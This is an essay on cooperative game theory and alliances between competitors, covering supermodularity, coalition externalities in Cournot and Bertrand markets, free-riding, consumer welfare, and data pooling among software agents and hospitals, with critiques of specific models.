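The function f gives the value a firm creates by itself, and the last term is the synergy, which is zero if either firm invests nothing. Pant and Yu compare a power form, f(a) = a^0.75, with a logarithmic form, f(a) = 20 × ln(1 + a). Both have diminishing returns. Each firm pays for its own investment, keeps the value it creates by itself and receives a pre-agreed share of the synergy, 55 percent for Samsung and 45 percent for Sony.

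So far this is a standard model of underinvestment. Pant and Yu then assume that each firm maximises its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by its dependence on the partner:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + D(i, j) × πⱼ

where π stands for a firm's payoff. An equilibrium is a pair of investments that neither firm wants to change alone, given these objectives.

The logarithmic form is simple enough to solve by hand. Pant and Yu set γ at 0.65. If the firms invest similar amounts, each invests up to the point where

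20 / (1 + a) = 1 − 0.325m

where m is the fraction of the synergy that the firm takes into account. This gives the following average investments:

| What a firm takes into account | m | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| No synergy | 0 | 19.0 |
| Its own share of the synergy | about 0.5 | 22.9 |
| Its own share, plus its partner's share weighted by dependence | about 0.86 | 26.7 |
| The whole synergy | 1 | 28.6 |

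Purely self-interested partners would invest 22.9 each, although 28.6 would maximise their joint profit. The dependence term closes about two-thirds of the gap.

That term is the most questionable part of the model. Pant and Yu say it represents rational self-interest, not altruism, because a firm that depends on its partners needs them to succeed. But if Samsung's success raised Sony's profits, the effect should already appear in Sony's own payoff. Sony needed Samsung's panels, but that didn't give it a reason to want Samsung to make a large profit, especially since Samsung could spend that profit on competing with Sony's televisions.

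### What one venture can show

Pant and Yu score each version of the model out of 60 for how well it matches the venture's history. The logarithmic form gets 58 and the power form 46. They differ mainly in the increase in cooperation they predict, measured by investment. The logarithmic form predicts an increase of 41 percent, from 19.0 to 26.87, while the power form predicts 166 percent. Pant and Yu put the historical increase at 15 to 50 percent.

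These scores are weak evidence for the model. Pant and Yu estimated the weights, tried several values of the other parameters, chose the scoring criteria and did the scoring, all for a single venture whose outcome they knew. Their more than 22,000 trials are runs of the model, not observations of other ventures, so their statistical tests show only that the two forms behave differently in simulations. The tests don't show whether either form would predict the outcome of another joint venture.

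The scores also depend heavily on the baseline. An earlier version of the report used the same logarithmic form with the same parameters but gave it only 45 points, against 30 for the power form. The predicted increase was 16.7 percent because it was measured from 22.9 instead of 19.0. As the table shows, self-interested partners would invest 22.9 with the synergy and 19.0 without it. The 16.7 percent therefore measures the effect of the dependence term, while the 41 percent also includes the ordinary incentive to earn a share of the synergy.

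Another of Pant and Yu's predictions doesn't follow from their equations. They consider a case in which Sony had found a second panel supplier. They lower Sony's dependence from 0.86 to 0.61, raise its share of the synergy to 51 percent, and predict that its investment would rise from 22.9 to 25.3. But the fraction of the synergy that Sony takes into account would fall from 0.92 to 0.81, so the equations imply that its investment would fall from about 27.4 to 26.2.

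The case does show that one can turn a qualitative account of a partnership into a model with plausible results, and that the power form exaggerates the response here. A stronger test would fix the parameters and scoring in advance and apply them to many ventures, including some that failed.

Even a successful test wouldn't establish supermodularity. Pant and Yu define complementarity as superadditivity, which is weaker than supermodularity when there are three or more players, and they check it only for two players.

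For larger groups, they replace the square root in the synergy term with the geometric mean of all the investments. If absent members count as investing nothing, only the grand coalition has any synergy, and the game is supermodular for any given investments. But if each coalition's synergy is calculated from only its own members' investments, the game may not even be superadditive. For example, if four firms each invest 10, the geometric mean is 10 for any pair and also for all four, so two separate pairs would have twice the synergy of the merged group.

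### Trust, loyalty and reciprocity

Three later reports in the series examine what might sustain contributions that a contract can't enforce. In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025), trust rises slowly when a partner cooperates and falls about three times as fast after a violation. The model also keeps a record of past violations, which limits how far trust can recover. A firm that depends heavily on its partner loses trust 27 percent faster after the same violation. Pant and Yu give the model 49 points out of 60 for reproducing the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance from 1999 to 2025.

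Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, study teams whose members share the output but bear the burden of their own effort. They attribute to Holmström the result that everyone will shirk. That is too strong if it means that nobody makes any effort, since the partners in the earlier example still provide half of the efficient amount. In the model, loyal members value the team's success and find effort less burdensome. The Apache web server project scores 60 out of 60. Fifteen people wrote more than 80 percent of its code changes, which fits the theme of unequal contributions, but a volunteer project may be a poor guide to rival companies.

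The report on reciprocity, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026), models partners that respond to each other's recent behaviour. A firm compares its partner's average contribution over the last few periods with a baseline, then raises or lowers its own. The response is capped, which prevents endless retaliation, and it is stronger if the firm trusts or depends on its partner. Apple's relationship with app developers from 2008 to 2024 scores 43 out of 51.

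These additions address a gap, since coalition games assume that agreements are binding. However, each report again relies on one case that Pant and Yu scored themselves. The extra parameters for trust, loyalty and memory also make it easier to fit a known history.

### An index of cooperation and competition

Members of the same coalition can be partners in some circumstances and substitutes in others. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2024) measures the balance between the two in games where every coalition either wins or loses, such as votes. *Coopetitive Index* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) extends the measure to games where a coalition's worth can take any value but never falls when someone joins.

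For two players i and j, the calculation starts with the amount by which j's presence changes what i adds to a group of outsiders, T:

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

A positive result means the two players are complements when T is present, and a negative result means they are substitutes. The index averages this amount over all groups of outsiders. If the weights are of the same kind as in the Shapley value, the average for a pair is the *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens had already defined.

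With three firms, the only possible groups of outsiders are nobody and the third firm, and each has a weight of one-half. For firms 1 and 2 when z is 100:

- without firm 3: 40 − 25 − 15 + 0 = 0
- with firm 3: 100 − 69 − 66 + 20 = −15
- index: (0 − 15) / 2 = −7.5

The negative index reflects their rivalry as partners for firm 3. When z is 115, both amounts are zero and so is the index.

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio also define an *absolute* index between −1 and 1, which divides the result by the average amount the pair adds to the outsiders. Firms 1 and 2 add 40 on their own and 80 when they join firm 3, an average of 60, so their absolute index is −7.5/60 = −0.125. The absolute index depends partly on what each firm earns alone. If we subtract the members' solo earnings from every coalition's worth, the index for the pair is still −7.5, but the pair adds an average of only 20, so the absolute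 index becomes −0.375.

In a supermodular game, no pair has a negative index, because none of the amounts being averaged is negative. But a game with no negative index may still not be supermodular, since positive and negative amounts can cancel out. In the job that any two of three players can do, two players are complements if the third is absent (1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1) and substitutes if the third is present (1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1). Every pair therefore has an index of zero, but the game isn't supermodular and its core is empty. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio find that such cancellation is common in voting games decided by a simple majority.

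The new index differs from the interaction index for groups of three or more. It considers every way of splitting the group into two parts and averages the interaction between them. Suppose a task worth 1 needs all three members of a group, any two of them, or only one:

| Members needed | Interaction index | Coopetition index |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | −2 | 0 |
| Any one | 1 | −1 |

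The interaction index gives the same value to a group whose members all need one another and a group in which any member can replace the rest. The coopetition index distinguishes between the two, which makes it more useful for judging whether a large partnership is likely to hold together. It still depends only on how much each coalition is worth, so it can't show whether a firm is withholding effort.

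### Do alliances between competitors last and pay?

Larger samples of real alliances suggest that competition between partners makes an alliance more fragile. In a 1996 study of about 200 joint ventures in the electronics industry, Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo found that ventures between direct competitors were more likely to fail than others. This is consistent with rivals holding back their best contributions, but they may also disagree more about strategy.

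In 2000, Pierre Dussauge, Bernard Garrette and Will Mitchell compared more than 200 alliances between competing firms and found more signs of learning when partners brought different capabilities than when they brought similar ones. Complementary partners may have the most to gain from working together, but each may also learn enough to manage without the other, so an investment that creates value can later weaken the investor's bargaining position.

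The evidence on whether these alliances benefit firms is mixed. René Belderbos, Martin Carree and Boris Lokshin reported in 2004 that, among about 2,000 innovative Dutch firms, those cooperating with competitors on research later had faster growth in productivity and in sales of new products. In 2007, María Jesús Nieto and Lluís Santamaría found that, among more than 1,000 Spanish manufacturers, collaborating with competitors was associated with innovations that were less novel. Both results could hold if rivals cooperate mainly on improvements that are profitable but not very original, though the Dutch study also found gains from products new to the market.

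None of these studies assigned firms to alliances at random. Firms that choose to work with a competitor may already be more productive, or may face problems that they can't solve alone. How long an alliance lasts is also an imperfect measure of success, since partners may end a venture once it has achieved its purpose. The fact that S-LCD lasted seven years doesn't show whether Samsung and Sony earned more than they would have apart, or whether they would have earned still more by investing at the level that maximised their joint profit.

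## Coalitions that affect outsiders

When two television makers build panels together, their competitors may respond by making more sets, cutting prices or looking for partners of their own. Each response changes what the venture earns. An ordinary coalition game cannot represent this, because it assigns each coalition a single worth regardless of what outsiders do.

An *externality* here is an effect that forming a coalition has on the payoffs of players outside it. It is positive if the outsiders gain and negative if they lose. In 1963 Thrall and Lucas introduced the *partition function*, which describes games in a way that includes these effects. It gives the worth v(S; P) of coalition S when the outsiders are grouped as P. An ordinary coalition game is the special case in which the worth of S does not depend on P.

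With this extra detail, describing a three-player game takes ten numbers instead of seven, because each player acting alone has one worth when the other two are apart and another when they are together. A ten-player game takes 562,595 numbers instead of 1,023.

Ray and Vohra explain how to derive these numbers from a market. The members of each coalition sign a binding agreement and choose their actions jointly. Coalitions have no agreements with one another, so each does the best it can given what the others are doing.

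### Three firms that choose how much to produce

The standard example is a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Suppose three identical firms have no costs, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If the others produce Y in total, a firm that produces q earns q × (1 − q − Y), which is highest when q = (1 − Y)/2. With m independent sellers, this holds for all of them when each produces 1/(m + 1). The price is then also 1/(m + 1), so each seller earns

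1/(m + 1)²

A merged group acts as one seller, however many firms it contains. Its worth therefore depends only on how many sellers are left in the market:

| Grouping | Output per seller | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 for each firm |
| Two merged | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 for the pair, 1/9 for the outsider |
| All merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 in total, or 1/12 per firm |

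When two firms merge, their combined profit falls from 2/16 to 1/9, while the outsider's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

The pair loses because the outsider expands its output from 1/4 to 1/3 when the pair cuts its own from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price. If the outsider had stayed at 1/4, the pair would have produced 3/8 and earned 9/64, which is more than 2/16.

Superadditivity fails here. The usual argument for it is that merged coalitions can carry on exactly as they did when they were separate, but *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi, 2012) points out that this argument breaks down if outsiders change their behaviour. The pair would earn its old 2/16 if it kept producing 1/2 and the outsider believed it would. But the outsider knows that if it stayed at 1/4, the pair would rather produce 3/8, so it does not expect the pair to keep producing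 1/2.

The problem gets worse with more firms. In a market of ten identical firms, a merger raises its members' combined profit only if at least nine firms join.

A merger of all three firms raises total profit to 1/4. But an equal split gives each firm only 1/12, and a firm could get 1/9 by staying out if the other two remained merged. No split can give every firm what it could earn as the lone outsider, because that would take 1/3 in total, more than the 1/4 available.

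### What would the others do?

A firm thinking of leaving therefore has to predict how the rest will respond. With a fixed assumption about the response, the partition function reduces to an ordinary coalition game, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption:

| If a group leaves, the others | One firm | Two firms | Three firms | Supermodular? | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the market | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | Yes | Every division without a negative share |
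| Split up | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | No | Includes the equal split |
| Stay together | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/4 | No | Empty |

The flooding assumption comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who defined a coalition's worth as what it can guarantee itself against the worst that outsiders can do. Outsiders can produce 1 unit and drive the price to zero, so any coalition without all three firms is worth nothing. A firm adds nothing when it joins first or second and 1/4 when it joins last, so the game is supermodular.

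This made sense for the games von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly had in mind, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. But firms that flood a market also hurt themselves. Suppose firm 1 leaves and produces 1/3. The other two can together earn 1/9 by producing a total of 1/3, or nothing by flooding. Even if they had signed a contract in advance that obliged them to flood, both would gain by cancelling it once firm 1 had left.

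Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, calls such threats "hardly credible" and shows that they lead to strange divisions. Even if the firms have different costs, the Shapley value gives them equal shares, because all are equally necessary to keep the market from being flooded. The core includes divisions that give nothing to the producer with the lowest costs.

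The other two assumptions are more plausible, and Chan proves general results for both in a Cournot market where costs differ. If a departure makes everyone else split up, the core is never empty. If the others stay together, the core is empty whenever there are more than two firms with nearly equal costs.

Ray and Vohra object to choosing any of these assumptions in advance. They want the theory to predict what the outsiders would do in their own interest. With three firms, this approach favours the merger. If firm 1 leaves, the other two earn a total of 1/9 as a pair but 2/16 if they separate, so they would split up too. Firm 1 would then earn 1/16, less than the 1/12 it gave up, so it has no reason to leave if it foresees this.

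By the same reasoning, a merger of four firms is stable, but a merger of five is not. An equal split among five gives each firm 1/20. If one leaves, the remaining four would earn 1/36 each by staying together or splitting up completely, but 1/32 each by regrouping as two pairs. Neither pair would then split, because the other would follow and every firm would earn 1/36. The firm that left therefore earns 1/16, which is more than the 1/20 it earned in the merger.

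These predictions assume that coalitions can break up but not form again. If the three firms could quickly renegotiate after a split, the loss from leaving would be brief, and the threat would be less effective.

### When quantity competition gives a supermodular game

Several results show that oligopoly games, which are coalition games among the few firms in a market, are supermodular. Most of these results rely on pessimistic assumptions about outsiders. *Oligopoly Games With and Without Transferable Technologies* (Norde, Pham Do and Tijs, 2000) assumes that each firm has a maximum capacity and a constant unit cost, and that the price falls linearly with output. It defines a coalition's worth as what the coalition can earn if all outsiders produce at full capacity.

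Norde and colleagues prove that the game is always supermodular if cooperating firms must each keep their own production methods, but not always if the whole coalition can use its cheapest one. Fishing companies can't easily share their methods because their costs depend on the ships they own, while potato farmers can lower each other's costs by sharing knowledge of sowing and irrigation.

In one example, firms A, B and C have capacities of 14, 8 and 12 and unit costs of 2, 4 and 16. The price is 60 minus total output.

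| Coalition | Worth if methods stay separate | Worth if members share the cheapest method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 336 | 336 |
| B | 176 | 176 |
| C | 121 | 121 |
| A and B | 512 | 528 |
| A and C | 520 | 625 |
| B and C | 321 | 440 |
| All three | 776 | 841 |

Without sharing, B adds 200 to C alone and 256 to A and C together. With sharing, B adds 319 to C alone but only 216 to A and C. C benefits greatly from B's method if it has nothing better, but A's method is even cheaper, so B's method adds nothing once A has joined.

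Sharing methods doesn't make the core empty, though. Norde and colleagues prove that if the firms join from lowest cost to highest and each receives what it adds, the resulting split is always in the core. Here A gets 336, B gets 192 and C gets 313.

Expecting outsiders to produce at full capacity is not very pessimistic in this example. If the three firms acted separately, A and B would produce all they could and C would produce 11 of its 12 units, because capacity is small compared with demand. Still, the assumption understates what a firm could gain by leaving. If A left and the other two stayed together without sharing methods, they would limit production to 15 units instead of 20, and A would earn 406 instead of 336.

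In *Convexity of oligopoly games without transferable technologies*, Driessen and Meinhardt (2005) give more general conditions on demand and costs under which such games are supermodular. They treat the large core as evidence about the stability of cartels (groups of rivals that agree to limit competition). This conclusion depends on whether the assumption about outsiders holds.

### Price competition

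Under price competition, outsiders tend to follow a merged group's price rise, which helps the merger instead of undermining it.

Suppose three firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales equal 1 minus three times its own price plus the sum of the other two prices. Acting separately, each charges 0.25 and earns 0.188. If two merge, they raise their prices to 0.318 and the outsider raises its price to 0.273. The pair now earns 0.405, more than the 0.375 its members earned apart, and the outsider earns 0.223. If all three merge, they charge 0.5 and earn 0.75, or 0.25 each.

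The merger is profitable for the pair, and the full merger is even more profitable. If outsiders act separately, the game is supermodular, because 0.75 + 0.188 is more than 0.405 + 0.405. A firm would not gain by leaving the full merger, even if the other two stayed together, because it would earn 0.223 instead of 0.25.

*Convexity of Bertrand oligopoly TU-games with differentiated products* (Lardon, 2019) proves that every game of this type is supermodular if the firms have the same constant unit cost and demand takes this symmetric form. The result holds whether outsiders harm the coalition as much as they can, which in this example means giving their products away, or each outsider separately chooses its own most profitable price.

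The second assumption is much more reasonable, but it still rules out the most tempting departure, in which one firm leaves and the rest keep their agreement. For example, in a market of ten firms, each firm's sales might equal 1 minus ten times its own price plus the sum of the other nine prices. Lardon's theorem applies, so the game is supermodular if outsiders act separately. A full merger pays each firm 0.25, but a firm that leaves while the other nine stay together can undercut them and earn 0.335.

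Lardon contrasts the theorem with a 2003 result by Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström for the same kind of market. In their version, a coalition that leaves predicts how the outsiders will regroup, and the core is empty if there are more than ten firms. The results differ only because they make different assumptions about what firms expect of one another.

The assumption about outsiders doesn't matter in a case Chan considers, where firms sell identical products but have different unit costs. Only the lowest-cost firm makes sales, at a price equal to the cost of its nearest rival. Suppose the costs are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and total sales are 1 minus the price. The lowest-cost firm earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 alone. If it joins with the second firm, it can raise the price to 0.2 and earn 0.16. If it joins with both rivals, it can charge 0.5 and earn 0.25. A merger between the two higher-cost firms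 changes nothing, because they still can't match the lowest-cost firm's unit cost. So there are no externalities, and Chan shows that the game is supermodular without any threat to flood the market.

### Free-riding

A firm or country *free-rides* on a coalition if it stays outside and benefits from what the members do. Eyckmans and colleagues give the examples of cartels and of public goods, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions or eradicating malaria. A country that stays out of a climate agreement gets most of the benefit without paying for the emission cuts.

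Other coalitions harm outsiders. The members of a customs union may impose tariffs on everyone else, and firms that share research may gain an advantage over competitors who have no access to it. This harm gives outsiders a reason to join. Whether a coalition of rivals attracts members depends partly on who benefits from its work. Firms have more reason to join a research alliance that keeps its results private, because outsiders can free-ride on published results.

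de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, discuss a small public-good example that Eric Maskin used in a 2003 lecture. Players a, b and c are worth 24 together. The pairs are worth 12 (a and b), 13 (a and c) and 14 (b and c). A player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, and if nobody cooperates, everyone gets nothing.

Suppose that each coalition divides its worth by an extension of the Shapley value. In the grand coalition, a, b and c then get 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Each would rather stay out and get 9. If the players announce in turn which coalition they want to be in, the first can announce that it will stay alone. The other two then do best to cooperate, since they would otherwise get nothing. The three players' total is 23, 22 or 21, depending on who announces first, instead of the grand coalition's 24.

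Each coalition that forms in this example divides everything it earns, so the loss comes from the players' choice of bargaining partners rather than from bad bargaining.

A better sharing rule might prevent this. Eyckmans and colleagues propose one that gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains. They consider markets or agreements with a single coalition, and call it stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. When externalities are positive, their rule stabilises the coalition with the highest total payoff, counting outsiders, among those with enough payoff of their own to give every member what it would get by leaving.

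The grand coalition in Maskin's example can't give every member what it would get by leaving, because that would take 27 and the coalition has 24. The pair b and c can, since either of them would get nothing by leaving the other. The total with a outside is 23, so the best this approach can achieve is 1 less than the grand coalition's 24. In the Cournot market, the approach can't stabilise any merger. A merged pair would need 2/16 and has 1/9, and a merger of all three firms would need 3/9 and has 1/4.

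Maskin argued that all players will cooperate if externalities are zero or negative, and proved it for three players in a particular bargaining procedure. De Clippel and Serrano show that this result doesn't extend to four players. In their counterexample, which has no externalities, the grand coalition is worth 120, but the players form two pairs worth 110 in total. Full cooperation can therefore fail in a game that is superadditive but not supermodular, even when coalitions don't affect outsiders.

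### Supermodularity with externalities

In a game without externalities, superadditivity guarantees that the grand coalition has the highest total payoff. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, showed that superadditivity no longer guarantees this when coalitions affect outsiders.

Suppose three firms earn 4 each on their own. Any two of them can form an alliance that earns 9, partly by taking customers from the third, which is left with 1. All three together earn 11. Forming the alliance raises the two firms' total from 8 to 9, and adding the third firm raises the total for all three from 10 to 11, but they earned 12 before the alliance formed. The first step is profitable only because the two allies don't bear the third firm's loss, and the second is profitable only because it repairs part of that damage.

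This can't happen with positive externalities. If a merger never reduces the total payoff of those who merge and never harms anyone else, the overall total can't fall. Superadditivity then makes the grand coalition best for the players as a group, although free-riding may still prevent it from forming.

Hafalir's remedy for the general case is a stronger condition, modelled on the supermodular inequality. Write S∖T for the members of S who are not in T. For any coalitions S and T, and any grouping P of the players outside both, the condition is

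v(S ∪ T; P) + v(S ∩ T; P, S∖T, T∖S) ≥ v(S; P, T∖S) + v(T; P, S∖T)

The groups after each semicolon are the coalitions that the outsiders form. Without these groups, the inequality is the same as the one for ordinary games. Hafalir proves that, under this condition, the grand coalition's total is the highest possible and a suitably defined core is non-empty.

With three players, it is easy to see why the total can't be higher when everyone is apart. Let v(1), v(2) and v(3) be what the players earn in that case. Applied to single players, the condition gives v(12) ≥ v(1) + v(2) and v(23) ≥ v(2) + v(3). Applied to the two pairs, it gives v(123) + v(2) ≥ v(12) + v(23). Combining the three inequalities leaves

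v(123) ≥ v(1) + v(2) + v(3)

In the example of the harmful alliances, the condition would require the three firms to earn at least 9 + 9 − 4 = 14 together, more than the 12 they earn apart.

But Hafalir's condition doesn't prevent free-riding. If every pair in Maskin's example were worth 12 and the other numbers stayed the same, the condition would hold, since 24 + 0 is at least 12 + 12. An equal split of the 24 would give each player 8, but each could still get 9 by staying out while the other two cooperated.

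Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter definition of convexity in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*. In their ordering, a coalition's position becomes "larger" when someone joins it or when the outsiders split into smaller groups. A game is convex if each of these changes is worth at least as much to a coalition in a larger position as to one in a smaller position.

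Games that are convex in this sense can therefore have only negative externalities. The empty coalition is worth zero however the players are grouped, so it gains exactly zero when others split up. Any nonempty coalition must gain at least zero from the same split, so a merger among outsiders never helps it.

The Cournot market can't be convex in this sense, however profitable the full merger is, because a firm gains when its rivals merge. But this result depends on counting a split among outsiders as growth, and another definition can give a different result. *Marginality and convexity in partition function form games* (Alonso-Meijide and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordering that compares two positions only if the players outside the larger coalition are grouped in the same way in both. The paper shows that convexity under this ordering amounts to supermodularity in every one of a set of ordinary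 coalition games. Each possible grouping of all the players gives one such game, in which, whenever a coalition forms, the others stay in whatever remains of their groups.

One of these games starts with all players in a single group and assumes that when a coalition leaves, everyone else stays together. If that game is supermodular, its core is non-empty, so some division of the grand coalition's worth can withstand free-riding. The modified version of Maskin's example is not supermodular because two potential free-riders would get 9 each, or 18 in total, but are worth only 12 as a pair. If a free-rider got only 6, the game would be supermodular, although outsiders would still gain from other players' cooperation. A grand coalition can therefore be stable despite positive externalities if they are small enough compared with what members gain.

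### What the public loses

In all of these results, "the best total" means the best total for the players, who do not include customers. We can measure what customers lose in the Cournot market using *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. When the price is 1 minus total output, consumer surplus equals half the square of total output.

| Grouping | Price | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Sum |
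|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Two merged | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| All merged | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

A full merger raises profits by 0.063 and reduces consumer surplus by 0.156, so buyers lose about $2.50 for every dollar the firms gain. The difference is the value lost on sales that no longer take place, because some buyers would pay more than the good costs to make but not the higher price.

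One response is to count buyers as players. Lardon describes a 1978 model by Mamoru Kaneko in which groups of firms and consumers can agree to trade among themselves. The model's core is empty when more than two firms sell the same product. In practice, millions of buyers can't negotiate with an industry, and competition law partly takes the place of that negotiation.

The instability of a cartel benefits the public. A supermodular game with a large core makes agreement easier, which is welcome if the partners are sharing a printing plant but harmful if they are fixing prices. A $10 million gain adds the same amount to a coalition's worth whether it comes from lower costs or higher prices, so judging whether a stable agreement is good requires knowing where the money comes from.

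Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, and courts won't enforce them, so rivals can't make such agreements binding, as coalition games assume. In a secret cartel of the three Cournot firms, each is supposed to produce 1/6. A firm that produces 1/3 instead raises its profit from 1/12 to 1/9 if the others keep to the agreement, and they can't sue it for cheating. Many authorities also offer immunity to the first member that reports a cartel, which makes leaving even more attractive. Cartels can still survive if the firms meet in the same market year after year and can punish cheating later.

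A merger avoids the problem of cheating because it puts the firms under one owner, so authorities review large mergers before they take place. In the Cournot model, a merger of two firms out of three is unprofitable without some other benefit, such as lower costs. Real mergers can often be expected to produce savings, and authorities must judge whether these are large enough to make up for weaker competition.

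Suppose the three firms each have a unit cost of c while they are separate, and a full merger would reduce it to zero. The merger would increase the sum of profits and consumer surplus if c is more than about 0.11. But the merged firm would charge 0.5, while the separate firms would charge (1 + 3c)/4, so the merger would raise the price unless c is at least 1/3. If c is between these two levels, the firms would gain more than their customers lose. Authorities in the United States and the European Union generally focus on the harm to customers, so they would have reason to block such a merger.

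The same distinction applies to cooperation short of a merger. Projects like the newspapers' shared presses or the carmakers' shared components can lower costs without any agreement on prices. They become harder to defend if the partners also use them to agree on how many papers to print or cars to build, since the savings don't depend on agreeing on output.

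## AI agents and pooled data: does the surplus really grow this way?

Software costs almost nothing to copy and combine, so a coalition of software agents might seem certain to be supermodular. Poddey and Scharmann (2019), in *On the importance of system-view centric validation for the design and operation*, argue that it would be. They describe an economy in which devices, online services and people's own software agents trade directly with one another instead of through a central platform. Each agent supplies a small module, and others can build it into larger services. The argument has four steps:

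1. Agents can recombine their modules freely, which produces capabilities that none of their designers had thought of.
2. The agents' joint worth is therefore supermodular.
3. The surplus grows with every agent that takes part, so the best coalition is the grand coalition.
4. Sharing the surplus according to contribution keeps the grand coalition stable, because the others would do better without anyone who took more.

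### What free recombination guarantees

If a coalition can use any combination of its members' modules, it can ignore a newcomer's module, so its worth never falls when someone joins. The game is also superadditive, because two coalitions that merge can keep running their old services side by side. Neither property guarantees that a newcomer adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

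Suppose a speech recogniser and a translator can together provide a service worth 10. A second translator, just as good as the first, would add 10 if it joined the recogniser alone, but nothing if the first translator had already joined. The game therefore isn't supermodular, even though the three agents can combine in every possible way.

The game would be supermodular under the stronger premise that every combination of agents creates some new value on top of what its smaller combinations create, because no group would then have a negative Harsanyi dividend. Here the group of three has a dividend of −10, because the two translation services duplicate each other. An open network will attract many such duplicates. Poddey and Scharmann even want healthy competition to provide key expertise, but competing providers are substitutes.

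They also misread the supermodular inequality. The term for the intersection of two coalitions only corrects for counting shared members twice, but they treat it as a possible harm from overlap that the benefits of combining must outweigh. Any harm that members do to one another must already be included in the coalitions' worths.

The third step needs only superadditivity, as long as coalitions don't affect outsiders. But Poddey and Scharmann quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz's view that such effects are pervasive.

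The fourth step is half right. The Shapley value is always in the core of a supermodular game, but so are much more unequal divisions. When the three firms together earn 115, firm 3 could take 75 instead of its Shapley value of 47.5, and the other two would still gain nothing by excluding it.

This is awkward for Poddey and Scharmann, who mainly worry that a few platforms will absorb most of the gains. If every valuable link runs through one platform, as all the links among the three firms run through firm 3, then giving that platform the whole surplus is a stable division. A rival platform that could replace it would limit its share but also make the game less supermodular.

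### Pooling data

Pooled data is easier to analyse than a whole economy of agents. Suppose three hospitals each have scans that could train a model to detect tumours. The model is worth 70 to a hospital if it is trained on one hospital's scans, 80 if it is trained on two hospitals' and 84 if it is trained on all three.

| Hospitals in the pool | Value of the model, counted once | What the newest member adds | Total value if every member uses the model | What the newest member adds |
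|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 160 | 90 |
| 3 | 84 | 4 | 252 | 92 |

If the pooled model's value is counted only once, returns diminish steeply as members join. But every member can use a copy, and counting the value of each copy makes the game supermodular. Chen (2019), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, uses a similar example to argue that conventional coalition games fit data sharing badly. Two owners each have a dataset worth 1 alone, and the datasets are worth 2 together. A conventional game divides the 2 equally, so each owner gets 1 and gains nothing by sharing, even though both could have the model worth 2.

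Contributions rise because a newcomer's data improves the model for everyone. The third hospital gets a model worth 84 and raises the value of the other two hospitals' models by 4 each, so it adds 92 in total. If the final model were worth 83 instead of 84, the third hospital would add only 89, less than the 90 that the second added, and the game would no longer be supermodular.

In larger pools, the borderline between rising and falling contributions is a model whose shortfall from its best possible value halves whenever the number of owners doubles. For example, if the model is worth 90 − 20/s to each of s owners, every owner after the first adds 90 to the total. If the shortfall follows a power law, contributions keep rising when it shrinks more slowly than this, because later owners still improve the model substantially, and fall after the second owner when it shrinks faster. Large neural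 networks usually improve slowly with extra data, so pools of owners who aren't rivals may often be supermodular.

Owners with unequal data still have to settle who pays whom. Suppose a large hospital's own model is worth 80, a small hospital's is worth 50, and a joint model would be worth 82 to each. The large hospital would gain 2 and the small one 32. Under the Shapley value, the small hospital would pay the large one 15, and each would gain 17.

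Chen would instead reward owners with models of different quality, partly because surveys suggest that people don't regard data and money as exchangeable. Giving the small hospital a model worth 67 would also limit its gain to 17. But nobody would get the missing 15, and the large hospital would still gain only 2.

### When the data owners compete

The total of 252 assumes that one member's better model doesn't hurt the others. Suppose the data owners are instead three firms competing for customers. When a firm's model improves by one point, the firm earns one more, and each of its rivals loses r because some of their customers switch. Each firm earns 70 if nobody pools.

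| Loss per point of a rival's improvement, r | Two firms pool: each member earns | Two firms pool: the outsider earns | All three pool: each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 84 |
| 1/4 | 77.5 | 65 | 77 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 60 | 70 |

When r is 1/4, a pool of all three firms has the highest total, 231, but no division of it is stable. Any pair could leave and earn 155, so the three firms would need at least 232.5 between them. If outsiders act separately, successive members add 70, 85 and 76, so the game is not supermodular, because the third member adds less than the second. Supermodularity fails once r exceeds 1/22, or about 0.05.

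When r is 1/2, one firm's gain equals its rivals' combined loss, so a pool of all three leaves each firm no better or worse off. Two firms can still gain at the third's expense by pooling without it.

*Federated learning* lets several owners train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each owner uses its own data to compute improvements to the model and shares only those improvements. This protects privacy, but competitors still get better models.

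*MarS-FL* (2021) models a market in which customers move to firms with better service, and a general improvement in models attracts new customers to the market. Values of r between 0 and 1/2 represent a mix of the two effects.

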